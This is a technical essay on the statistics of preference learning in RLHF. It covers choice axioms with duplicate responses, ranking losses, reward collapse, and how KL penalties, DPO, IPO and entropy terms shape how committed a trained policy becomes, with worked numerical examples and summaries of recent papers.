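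If 70 per cent of people prefer the informative style and choose at random among three near-duplicate informative responses, each of those gets 23 per cent of the picks, while the single concise response gets 30 per cent. A softmax fit then scores the concise response log(0.3/0.233), or 0.25, above the others. The informative responses would score higher only if more than 75 per cent of people preferred that style. If the same population instead compared one informative response with one concise response, the fit would put the informative style 0.85 ahead.

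A serious defence of the axiom also involves duplicates. Yellott imagines someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and then between k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same for every k. He proves that, among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this, and Gumbel noise implies the axiom. With mirrored Gumbel noise, if A beats B with probability 0.75, offering two copies of each raises the chance of choosing an A to 0.84.

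But the argument requires every option to have the same number of copies. Language models produce some answers much more often than others, and the axiom fails exactly when the copies are uneven. Independent noise is also implausible for near-duplicates, since a labeller who dislikes the tone of one response will usually dislike it in a paraphrase. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce himself expected complex choices to depend on how people first sort the options into categories. A cat lover who chooses the animal first and then the word is sorting options this way. Fang and colleagues mention the standard example of commuters offered a red bus and an otherwise identical blue one, and say that modellers often keep the axiom because it makes the mathematics tractable.

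The entropy argument is difficult to extend to many options because entropy depends on what counts as a separate outcome. With one concise response and three informative ones, before anyone has expressed a preference, the highest-entropy distribution gives the informative style a probability of 0.75 if each response is an outcome, but 0.5 if each style is. A developer who knows which responses are duplicates can correct for this by giving each copy a weight of one divided by the number of copies, and multiplying exp(reward) by that weight. In the example with a 70 per cent majority, the informative style then scores 0.85 above the concise one, as it does on pairs. The developer must still judge how similar two responses need to be to share a weight, because the labels don't determine this.

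Pairwise data avoid the worst of this flaw, because two copies of one answer never appear in the same comparison as a third answer and so can't compete for the same pick. Xu and colleagues find the flaw less pronounced in the usual RLHF procedure, though it doesn't disappear. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses a related requirement, that adding copies of existing responses should leave the learned reward function unchanged. The paper notes that this is stronger than the corresponding rule for elections, which protects only the winner.

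Bradley-Terry fits can violate this requirement when preferences do not have the Bradley-Terry form. In the earlier example, three labellers rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Even though no labeller's opinion of A or B changes, including C lowers A's fitted probability of beating B from 0.6 to 0.42. Adding an exact copy of C, still with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, lowers it to 0.32, because B's wins over C now count twice.

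*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation of the full RLHF procedure. With two options, the trained policy chose the majority's favourite almost every time. After the researchers added a third option, the policy gave almost all its probability to the other original option.

Removing duplicates before collecting comparisons would reduce the effect, but the labels don't reliably identify them. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* notes, two responses that everyone values equally can have different comparison results by chance.

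## How do rewards behave when training on rankings runs to convergence?

If a flexible reward model trains to convergence on one ranking per prompt, the rewards for each prompt form a pattern that depends only on the number of responses. For two prompts with the same number of responses, the spread of rewards is the same even if one prompt's responses are nearly equal in quality and the other's differ widely. This happens whether the developer splits each ranking into pairs or uses the Plackett-Luce likelihood.

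### Two losses for one ranking

A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise preferences. A developer can apply the logistic loss to each pair, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or treat the ranking as K − 1 successive choices of the best remaining response and add up their softmax losses, which gives the Plackett-Luce negative log-likelihood. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to rank behaviour in control tasks, notes that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure.

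Pairs taken from the same ranking are dependent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, but a loss that splits the ranking into pairs counts this third preference as a new observation. A ranking of nine responses carries at most log 9!, or 12.8 nats, of information, while the 36 pairs it implies would carry up to 25.0 nats if they were independent.

Treating pairs split from the same ranking as independent makes the fitted rewards look too precise. If many people rank the same K responses, all equally good, the variance of the rewards fitted to these pairs is (K + 1)/3 times what the formula for independent comparisons gives. For nine responses the factor is 3.3, so the 36 pairs carry about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. Counting every label 3.3 times would not move the minimum of the loss, but it would make an L2 penalty chosen for independent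 comparisons too weak.

Splitting rankings into pairs also gives long rankings more weight. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, compared with three in a ranking of four. If every pair counts equally, a prompt with nine responses has six times the weight of a prompt with four. InstructGPT's loss removes this difference between prompts by averaging over each prompt's pairs.

The repetition made InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one data set. Putting all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch stopped the overfitting and improved validation accuracy and loss. It also saved computation, since the network processed each response only once.

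### When splitting recovers the true rewards

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true rewards as the data grow without limit. Pairs split from the same ranking are dependent, but they can still give a consistent estimator if the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the developer keeps the right pairs.

Under Plackett-Luce, the labeller fills position k of a ranking by picking from the responses that remain. For any two of those responses, the odds that the labeller picks one rather than the other are the exponential of their reward gap. Comparing the picked response with every response ranked below it therefore produces pairs with the correct Bradley-Terry odds. Statisticians call this set of pairs a position-k breaking. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves that, with equal weights on all pairs of alternatives, splitting rankings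 into pairs is consistent for Plackett-Luce if and only if the pairs form a weighted union of position-k breakings. Keeping all K(K − 1)/2 pairs from a ranking of K responses meets this condition, and so does comparing only the top response with each of the others.

A developer who keeps only the best and worst responses of each ranking, to get clearer comparisons, inflates the gaps between rewards. Suppose responses A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so that the true gap is log 2, or 0.69, both between A and B and between B and C. A comes first and B last in 19.0 per cent of rankings, and the reverse happens in 5.7 per cent, so the odds of A over B in the retained pairs are 3.3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. With unlimited data, the fit puts A 1.20 above B and B 0.88 above C, so the gap between A and C is 2.08 instead of 1.39. Keeping only pairs that are adjacent in the ranking has the opposite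 effect, and reduces the odds of A over B to 1.7 to 1.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the full split of rankings into pairs with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features with bounded weights, and that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under these assumptions, both estimators converge to the true reward in the directions that the data cover, with an error of order 1/√n for n rankings.

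Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the Plackett-Luce fit contains a factor that grows with K, but their bound for the split pairs does not. They attribute this to a loose analysis. In the limit of many rankings, the Plackett-Luce fit is more precise, because it is a maximum-likelihood estimator and so has the smaller variance. For equally good responses, split pairs need only about 4 per cent more rankings to reach the same precision when K is 3, and 14 per cent more when K is 9.

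In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Han and Xu (2023) study the case where the number of ranked items grows. They find that the full likelihood and several simpler substitutes all give consistent estimates if the comparisons link the items well enough, so choosing among them is a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation.

These results favour Plackett-Luce only if labellers rank by repeatedly picking the best remaining response. They also assume bounded rewards, and the bounds in Zhu and colleagues' paper worsen exponentially as the allowed reward range widens. A network that fits one ranking per prompt without error has no finite optimum, so consistency and variance are of little use for predicting where its rewards end up.

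### The margin that a fitted ranking maximises

Soudry and colleagues extended their maximum-margin theorem to the softmax loss. Their classifier has a weight vector for each of K classes and predicts the class with the highest score. If some weights classify every training example correctly, gradient descent approaches the direction of the smallest weights that score the correct class at least 1 above every other class on each example.

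*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result does not depend on the softmax formula. The paper considers losses that depend only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores. The main requirement is an exponential tail in each gap. If such a loss is also convex, smooth and strictly decreasing, gradient descent again approaches the maximum-margin direction.

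The theorem covers the softmax loss and a loss that sums log(1 + e^(−z)) over the gaps, which a developer gets by pairing the best response with each of the others. The proof assumes that a certain set of equations has a solution, which remains unproven for most multiclass data. Soudry and colleagues had made the same assumption. Ravi and colleagues found that it held in all 2,000 artificial data sets they checked.

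A reward model applies one weight vector to K responses instead of K weight vectors to one input, but the argument should carry over because it depends only on the reward gaps and the vectors that produce them. For a ranking, the loss of each Plackett-Luce pick is close to the sum of e^(−z) over the reward gaps z to the remaining responses, and the response ranked immediately below usually contributes the largest term. Summing the losses over all picks gives the same exponential terms as splitting the ranking into pairs, so both methods lead to the same maximum-margin problem.

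In that problem, the fit maximises the smallest reward gap between neighbouring responses in any ranking, for a fixed size of the weights. Other pairs add no further constraints because their gaps are sums of neighbouring gaps. For example, the gap between first and third place is the sum of two neighbouring gaps, so it is at least twice the smallest one. A ranking of nine responses therefore contributes 8 constraints rather than 36.

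If every response has its own reward, the rewards in the solution are evenly spaced. For three responses they are proportional to 1, 0 and −1, and for four to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Gradient descent approaches this spacing slowly. With four responses, the middle gap ends up smaller than the outer two by log(4/3), or about 0.29, which matters less as all three gaps grow. Even small gaps between neighbours can produce extreme predictions. With nine responses and a gap of 1, the best response's reward is 8 above the worst's, which gives a 0.9997 probability that the best is preferred to the worst.

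*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) establishes multiclass results for Adam and for signed gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient. The favoured direction generally depends on the optimiser, but when each response has its own free reward, maximising the ℓ∞ margin also requires evenly spaced rewards. Switching from gradient descent to an optimiser that favours the largest ℓ∞ margin would therefore not make the spacing depend on the prompt.

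Shared features can preserve differences in reward gaps between prompts. Suppose length is the only feature and the longer response always ranks higher. One prompt has responses of 100, 110 and 120 words, and another has responses of 100, 200 and 400 words. The maximum-margin solution sets the reward gaps between neighbouring responses to 1 on the first prompt, which makes them 10 and 20 on the second. A network flexible enough to adjust each response's reward separately would instead make all four gaps equal.

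### Reward collapse with bounded rewards

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) identified this loss of information about the prompt and called it reward collapse. Its theory concerns rewards confined to a fixed range, which gives the loss a finite optimum even on separable data. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer has one ranking of K responses for each prompt, and minimises a sum over pairs of some decreasing, strictly convex function of the reward gap, such as the logistic loss.
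2. The network is flexible enough to give every response any reward in the range. The minimisation then splits into a separate problem for each prompt.
3. Each of these problems contains only the positions in the ranking, so it is the same for every prompt with K responses. The text of the prompt and of the answers has dropped out.
4. Strict convexity gives the problem a single solution, so every prompt ends with the same K rewards.

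With three responses and rewards between 0 and a maximum M, the loss falls as the top reward rises and the bottom one drops, so the top reward settles at M and the bottom one at 0. The middle reward m then minimises log(1 + e^(−(M − m))) + log(1 + e^(−m)). This expression is convex and symmetric around M/2, so m = M/2.

Four responses give a less obvious result. The top and bottom rewards are again M and 0, and by symmetry the other two are a and M − a. Setting the slope to zero gives

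σ(a − M) = σ(−a) + σ(M − 2a)

The left side is the downward push on the second response from its loss to the first, and the right side is the upward push from its wins over the other two. With M = 1, the upward push is stronger over the whole range. Even at a = 1, the upward push is 0.54 and the downward push is 0.50, so the second response's reward rises until it equals the first's. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the model gives the first response a 50% chance of beating the second, although the labeller ranked it higher. The tie disappears only when M exceeds log 3, or about 1.1.

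The Plackett-Luce loss has the same weakness. With three responses, it gives the middle-ranked one a reward of ½ log(e^M + 1), which is slightly above M/2 and again the same for every prompt.

| Maximum reward M | Three responses, split pairs | Three responses, Plackett-Luce | Four responses, split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1, 0.66, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1.00, 0 | 2, 1.06, 0 | 2, 1.60, 0.40, 0 |
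| 5 | 5, 2.50, 0 | 5, 2.50, 0 | 5, 3.41, 1.59, 0 |
| 10 | 10, 5.00, 0 | 10, 5.00, 0 | 10, 6.68, 3.32, 0 |

As the bound M grows, the rewards approach the even spacing of the maximum-margin solution. The bounded and unbounded cases therefore agree in the limit, but when the range is narrow, responses that the labeller ranked differently can receive the same reward.

### The experiment and the proposed remedy

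A test of the prediction used a data set in which an answer's length was its true reward. For some prompts, the answer lengths were evenly spread, while for others they clustered around a short length and a long one. When all prompts shared the same loss, the reward distributions for the two types of prompt converged toward each other during training, as the theory predicts.

The proposed remedy is to let the loss depend on the prompt. For a prompt with clear right and wrong answers, training can maximise the sum of the reward gaps. With four responses and rewards between 0 and 1, this gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. For an open-ended prompt, training can minimise the sum of 1/gap, which becomes very large when two rewards are close. This gives rewards of 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0. In the experiment, the prompt-dependent loss kept the reward distributions for the two kinds of prompt distinct.

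This works only if the developer knows which type each prompt belongs to. The developer's choice of loss determines the shape of the reward distribution, and misclassifying a prompt would give four equally good poems two high scores and two low ones. The experiment also used noise-free rankings, whereas human labellers disagree. The experiment is good evidence that the predicted collapse can happen in a trained network, but weaker evidence that it happens in ordinary reward models, which usually have unbounded rewards and train for about one epoch.

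*ECHO* (2026) reports that policies trained directly on ranked lists, with no separate reward model, can also fail despite good ranking scores. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with a Plackett-Luce loss on lists of four responses from a driving task. On 600 new lists, the policy identified the best response 99.5 per cent of the time. Yet within 504 steps, 89 per cent of the probability that had moved away from the original model's choices had gone to one meaningless token, "textt", and almost every sampled response repeated it. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed similarly.

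The mechanism differs from reward collapse, which concerns how rewards are spaced within a ranking. In *ECHO*, the damage affected text outside the lists, and a ranking loss does not directly control the probability of that text.

### Collapsed rewards and maximum entropy

The collapsed rewards solve an entropy problem of their own. In the earlier derivation, the total logistic loss was the maximum, over all pairwise probabilities, of the summed entropy plus each reward times the difference between expected and observed wins. Suppose every reward must lie between 0 and M. Minimising over the rewards now puts a response at M if it has fewer expected wins than it had in the data, and at 0 if it has more. So

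lowest loss with bounded rewards = max over p of [Σ H(p_ij) − M × total shortfall in wins]

The total shortfall is the sum of the missing wins over all responses that have too few, so the bound on the rewards acts as a penalty on each missing win. With three responses and M = 1, the fitted probabilities are 0.62 for each neighbouring pair and 0.73 for first against third. Their summed entropy is 1.91 nats, out of a maximum of 2.08, and the top response's expected number of wins is 0.65 below the two observed. Raising M to 5 reduces the entropy to 0.58 nats, and without a bound it falls to zero, as it does on any separable data.

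Reward collapse is compatible with the maximum-entropy property because every ranking of three responses has win totals of 2, 1 and 0. Maximising entropy under those totals must therefore give the same predictions for a prompt about poems as for one about capital cities. The predictions are as uncertain as possible for a given M, but the developer chooses M. They are also equally confident after one ranking and after a hundred identical ones.

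Repeated rankings of the same responses can supply the missing information. When six labellers ranked three responses A, B, C and four ranked them C, B, A, the split-pair fit gave a reward gap of only 0.27 between neighbouring responses. If all ten labellers had ranked them A, B, C, each gap would be 2.5 with M set to 5. Two prompts with these rankings would therefore keep different rewards under the same loss, because their win totals differ.

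## Do these rewards lead to a policy that stays uncommitted?

The policy stays uncommitted only if the reward gaps are small compared with the KL coefficient β and the reference policy spreads its probability widely. Among policies with the same average reward, the KL penalty selects the one closest to the reference policy. But when β is 0.1 or lower, as in some experiments, a three-to-one split among labellers can lead the policy to choose the majority's preferred response almost every time.

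### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the maximum, define the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Solving this for r(y) and substituting, as in the proof of the log-sum-exp identity for K options, turns the objective into

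β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Any other policy with the same average reward as the best policy, π*, has a lower objective, so its divergence from the reference policy must be larger. If the reference policy gave K responses equal probability, the divergence would be log K minus the policy's entropy, so π* would have the highest entropy, and be the most uncommitted, of all policies with its average reward.

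The developer sets that average reward through β. When β is small, the average reward is close to its maximum, and every distribution with that average puts nearly all its probability on the top response.

### Two responses at two penalty strengths

Suppose labellers prefer response A to B three times in four, the reward gap is log 3, and the reference policy produces each response half the time. The formula multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(gap/β). With β = 1, the odds are 3 to 1, so the policy produces A 75 per cent of the time, as often as labellers prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 1, so the policy produces A 99.998 per cent of the time. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.56 nats to 0.0002.

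At β = 0.1, the policy would produce A 75 per cent of the time only if the reward gap were 0.11, which corresponds to labellers who split 53 to 47. A well-calibrated reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a moderate policy. An overconfident reward model makes the policy favour A even more strongly. At β = 1, tripling the gap from 1.1 to 3.3 raises A's probability from 75 to 96 per cent.

If the reference policy instead produces B nine times as often as A, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.9998 at β = 0.1, 0.25 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 10. The last value is close to the reference policy's 0.10, so a large β preserves any commitment the reference policy already has.

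Developers have a reason to choose a small β, because the probabilities of whole texts vary widely. If two responses of 100 tokens differ by 0.1 nats per token in their average log-probability, the reference policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce one as the other. Offsetting this difference requires a reward gap of 10 at β = 1, but only 0.5 at β = 0.05, the value that Hong and colleagues used.

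### DPO and unanimous labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for π* in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so a developer can train the policy directly on the labels with the loss

log(1 + exp(−βh))

The log-ratio gap h is log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response minus its value for the other response, and βh serves as the reward gap.

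If every labeller prefers A to B, the loss-minimising reward gap is infinite, and the formula gives B a probability of zero for any β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic. Unanimity is common in small samples because a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

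The problem is that log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds as much to its reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. The policy therefore has as much incentive to make a tiny improvement when preferences are nearly unanimous as to make a large one when they are evenly split.

Standard RLHF should then fail in the same way as DPO, since both have the same optimum. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Early stopping or a penalty in reward model training keeps the reward gaps finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. In the earlier example of a single unanimous comparison, the gap had reached 4.57 after 100 units of time, which gives B a probability of 0.01 at β = 1 with an even reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it has to rely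 on stopping the policy's own training early.

This is the clearest practical role for implicit regularisation in the procedure, but it also depends on β. With the same gap of 4.57 and β = 0.1, B's probability is about 10⁻²⁰, so an underfitted reward model can still lead to an extremely committed policy.

### A squared loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log-odds with a bounded function of the probability of winning. To get a response's reward, their general objective applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to its probability of beating each opponent, then averages the results over opponents drawn from the policy that produced the data. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this average is the usual reward up to a constant. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is the average probability of winning, which lies between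 0 and 1. They call this second method identity preference optimisation (IPO).

That average probability is the Borda count, so IPO can still rank a response first when a majority prefers another one, as a Bradley-Terry fit can.

The method needs only the comparisons. For each labelled pair, the loss asks the log-ratio gap to equal 1/β when the first response won and 0 when it lost. Including the pair in both orders and averaging leaves, apart from a constant,

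(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is again measured in favour of the preferred response. If a share p of labellers prefers A, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is finite even at p = 1. The table shows the probability that the best policy gives to A when the reference policy produces each response half the time.

| Share preferring A | Logistic, β = 1 | Squared, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.1 | Squared, β = 0.1 |
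|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.525 |
| 75% | 0.750 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.622 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The squared loss keeps some information about how labellers split, which the hinge loss discards. However, like label smoothing, it treats one label the same as a hundred unanimous ones. A small β can still make the policy nearly certain, so the method guarantees only that β still has an effect.

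*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a policy loss from any convex loss on the reward gap by replacing that gap with the log-ratio gap. The logistic loss gives DPO, and the squared loss gives IPO. The exponential loss, which matched no existing method, would also keep widening gaps without limit.

### The two losses in a summarisation experiment

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) compared the two losses on a standard task, summarising Reddit posts. They started from a 770-million-parameter T5 language model fine-tuned on human summaries, and at regular intervals used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge whether the policy's summaries were better than the initial model's.

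Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. This happened whether the loss measured probabilities relative to the reference policy or used them directly, though with the squared loss, the relative measure gave consistently better summaries.

Late in training, the average log-ratio gap h was 73.2 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. These figures overstate the difference because Agarwal and colleagues used different values of β, 0.1 for the logistic loss (the best value for that loss) and 0.5 for the squared loss. Multiplying by β gives implicit reward gaps of 7.3 and 2.3, so the logistic gap was about three times as large, not sixteen times. The gap with the squared loss was also above its target, which is h = 2 at β =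 0.5 for the form used here, (βh − 1)².

The experiment also shows that a wide gap doesn't mean the preferred response has become likely. With the logistic loss, the probabilities of both responses fell steeply, and the rejected one fell faster. Suppose the policy starts by giving each response a probability of 0.3 and ends by giving the preferred one 0.03 and the other 0.0003. The preferred response is then 100 times as likely as the other and the loss has gone down, but 97 per cent of the probability is on responses that no labeller compared. With the squared loss, both probabilities also fell, but less steeply.

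In theory, the logistic loss barely constrains the policy when the implicit reward gap is large, because the loss is nearly flat there. Widening the gap from 7.3 to 8.3 lowers the loss by only 0.0004, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the policy's odds between the two responses by 22,000. A policy can therefore be very close to the minimum loss but far from the intended distribution. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on this distance that grows as the curvature of the loss shrinks. At the measured gaps, the curvature was 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss. This supports using the squared loss to train a policy directly, but the experiment didn't test whether the squared loss would also improve a separate reward model.

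### Preference collapse

Even with a perfectly calibrated reward model and β = 1, the trained policy can be committed if the reference policy is one-sided. Suppose labellers prefer A to B by 60 to 40, but the reference policy produces B 99 times as often as A. The trained policy's odds for A are 1.5/99, so it produces A about 1.5 per cent of the time, although most labellers prefer A. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect, in which some people's preferences have virtually no effect on the policy, preference collapse.

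Changing β doesn't solve the problem. A value of 0.081 would give A exactly 60 per cent in this example, but another pair would need a different value. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't solve it either, because the reference policy's odds remain in the formula.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. The reward model's preferences for the same pairs were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length cause the reference policy's lopsided probabilities, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

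Their remedy is a different regulariser. They ask which function R of a response's probability, added to its reward, makes the best policy equal to the softmax of the rewards. At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. If the policy is the softmax, r equals log π plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

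The terms with C₁ and C₂ only add constants to the objective, so −log π is in effect the only solution. Its average over the policy's responses is the Shannon entropy, so the objective becomes the average reward plus the entropy, where the entropy has a coefficient of 1. The softmax of the rewards maximises this objective, by the K-option identity.

Applying this objective directly encourages nonsense. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. A single sensible response would need a reward about 207 higher than every other response's to get even half of the probability. In tests on OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own text, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

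The researchers therefore apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They measure the result by the KL divergence of the policy's relative preference between two responses from the reward model's preference. At β = 1, this fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, which is still large. A policy that always chose a response the reward model preferred with probability 0.2 would score 1.61.

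Although the match was better, the reported entropy was lower than under the KL penalty in all nine settings that the paper compares for Llama-2-7B, for example 0.79 instead of 1.05. Values this small are probably averages per token. The responses were also longer, with an average length of 254 instead of 108, so the entropy of a whole response may have risen. An entropy term can reward length, because each additional uncertain token adds to the total.

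Matching labellers' preferences makes sense only for some prompts. If three labellers in four recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a matching policy gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Xiao and colleagues limit the aim to prompts where the answer depends on opinion. Even for those prompts, it requires a well-calibrated reward scale, because inflated gaps between rewards would make the softmax put nearly all its probability on one answer.

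### The reward model as an estimate of a distribution

The case for the softmax policy is stronger if the rewards describe a distribution that labellers already have in mind. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that a labeller has an implicit distribution p over responses and prefers A to B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). They prove that the logistic loss is then lowest when exp(reward) is proportional to p. Reward training becomes density estimation, recovering p from comparisons rather than samples.

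The theorem requires every pair of responses to have some chance of appearing in the data. In a simulation that met this condition, the researchers drew 32,768 pairs of numbers between −10 and 10 and labelled them using a distribution with two peaks. A small neural network trained on the labels recovered both peaks.

Under this view, the KL-penalised policy is proportional to the reference policy's probability times p to the power 1/β. Training therefore changes even a reference policy that already matches the annotator. If both give A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25, the trained policy at β = 1 gives A 0.9. It is more committed than either because the formula combines the reference policy and the rewards as if they were separate evidence.

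Dumoulin and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when annotators have different distributions. Suppose half of them have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for responses A, B and C, and the other half have 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Across both groups, A beats B 50.5 per cent of the time, C beats B equally often, and A and C are even. The softmax of the fitted rewards therefore gives each response about a third. This policy has high entropy, but it gives B about 33 per cent, while each group's own distribution gives it only 9 per cent.

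*Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that the developer wants to obtain a target policy π_t, and that labellers prefer A to B with probability π_t(A)^γ / (π_t(A)^γ + π_t(B)^γ), where γ is a positive number. The reward is then γ log π_t plus a constant. On this basis, the paper criticises the standard objective, which includes a penalty with weight β that draws the model towards its starting point. It argues that such a penalty should fade as data accumulate, but the policy becomes deterministic if β goes to zero and never reaches the target if β doesn't.

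One of the paper's alternatives minimises the KL divergence of the policy from the estimated target. This is equivalent to maximising the average reward plus γ times the policy's entropy, so the objective resembles RLHF with an added entropy term. The paper proves that the estimated policy approaches the target, with an error of order 1/n for n comparisons. The proof assumes that the target belongs to a finite class of policies, that all log-probabilities stay within a bounded range after centring, and that the data cover the responses the target would produce.

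The comparisons cannot determine γ, so the developer has to choose it. If three in four labellers prefer A, the target policy's odds for A are 3 to 1 when γ is 1, 9 to 1 when it is 0.5 and 59,049 to 1 when it is 0.1. All three values of γ fit the data equally well. The distribution-learning view explains why an entropy term belongs in the objective, but how committed the policy becomes still depends on γ, just as it depends on β in the standard method.

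### Entropy without a reference policy

If entropy is what keeps a policy uncommitted, a developer might drop the reference policy altogether. Writing out the KL penalty shows what would be lost:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β × average of log π_ref(y)

The second term rewards text that the reference policy finds likely. If the reference log-probability is −100 for a sensible response and −500 for gibberish, then at β = 0.05 this term lowers the reward for gibberish by 20 points relative to the sensible response. Maximum-entropy RLHF keeps the entropy term but drops this one, which removes the protection against gibberish.

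*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) connects this objective to SimPO, a popular method that trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a reference policy. The best policy under an entropy bonus with coefficient α is proportional to exp(r/α), so the reward is α log π plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant. Setting α to β divided by the response's length and subtracting a margin from the gap gives SimPO's loss.

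This derivation is exact only for responses of equal length, because α is treated as a single number when the constant cancels. If α varies with length from the start, the maximisation leaves an extra β/length term in each reward. For responses of 50 and 100 tokens and β = 1, this changes the gap by only 0.01, so the connection still holds closely.

SimPO works well on fixed data, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus would also work in ordinary RLHF, where the policy generates new responses during training. They trained two Pythia language models on the Reddit summarisation task and had GPT-4o-mini compare their summaries with human ones.

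For the 1-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ led to overoptimisation at every entropy coefficient, with the policy exploiting the reward model while its summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the stable runs won 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons, up from 30 to 35 per cent before RLHF. But a run without an entropy bonus won about 50 per cent, so the low learning rate accounts for most of the gain.

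The model with 2.8 billion parameters did worse. None of its entropy-regularised runs improved on the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty, the same model did well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The KL penalty also needed careful tuning, because a small change in its coefficient could turn a good run into an overoptimised one.

Entropy tended to fall and then stabilise in the good runs, and to rise in the overoptimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that entropy makes the exploitation worse. Causation could also run the other way, since a policy that drifts into unnatural text may become less predictable. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it rules out high entropy as a sign of a healthy policy. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because its fixed data and its margin partly substitute for a reference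 policy.

### Retraining on the policy's own responses

A common response to overoptimisation is to repeat the procedure. Labellers compare responses from the current policy, the developer retrains the reward model on these labels, and policy training continues. This should correct errors the policy has exploited, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that it can reinforce them.

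In their analysis, changing the policy affects its average reward in two ways. It changes which responses the current reward model scores, and it changes the data used to train the next reward model. Standard training accounts only for the first effect. Accounting for the second adds a steering term to each response's reward. This term measures how much the policy's average score would change after retraining if that response had slightly more weight in the data.

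For an overrated response, this term tends to be negative, because an accurate label would lower the scores of similar responses. A policy trained with the term would therefore avoid many errors before new labels corrected the reward model. Standard training omits the term, so the policy keeps optimising for overrated responses. In experiments with small networks, Gauthier and colleagues found the resulting collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's preferences.

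They propose adding an approximation of the steering term to policy training. In their tests, it prevented the collapse in simple simulated environments and, with Llama-3.2-1B, produced better responses than standard training. The term could also work against the developer. It still measures success by the learned reward, so it favours any response that would make the next reward model give higher rewards, whether or not they are warranted.

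The theory requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, so that retraining has a single finite solution. The logistic loss has no finite solution on separable data. Adding an L2 penalty guarantees a single finite solution for a linear model, but not for a fully trained network.

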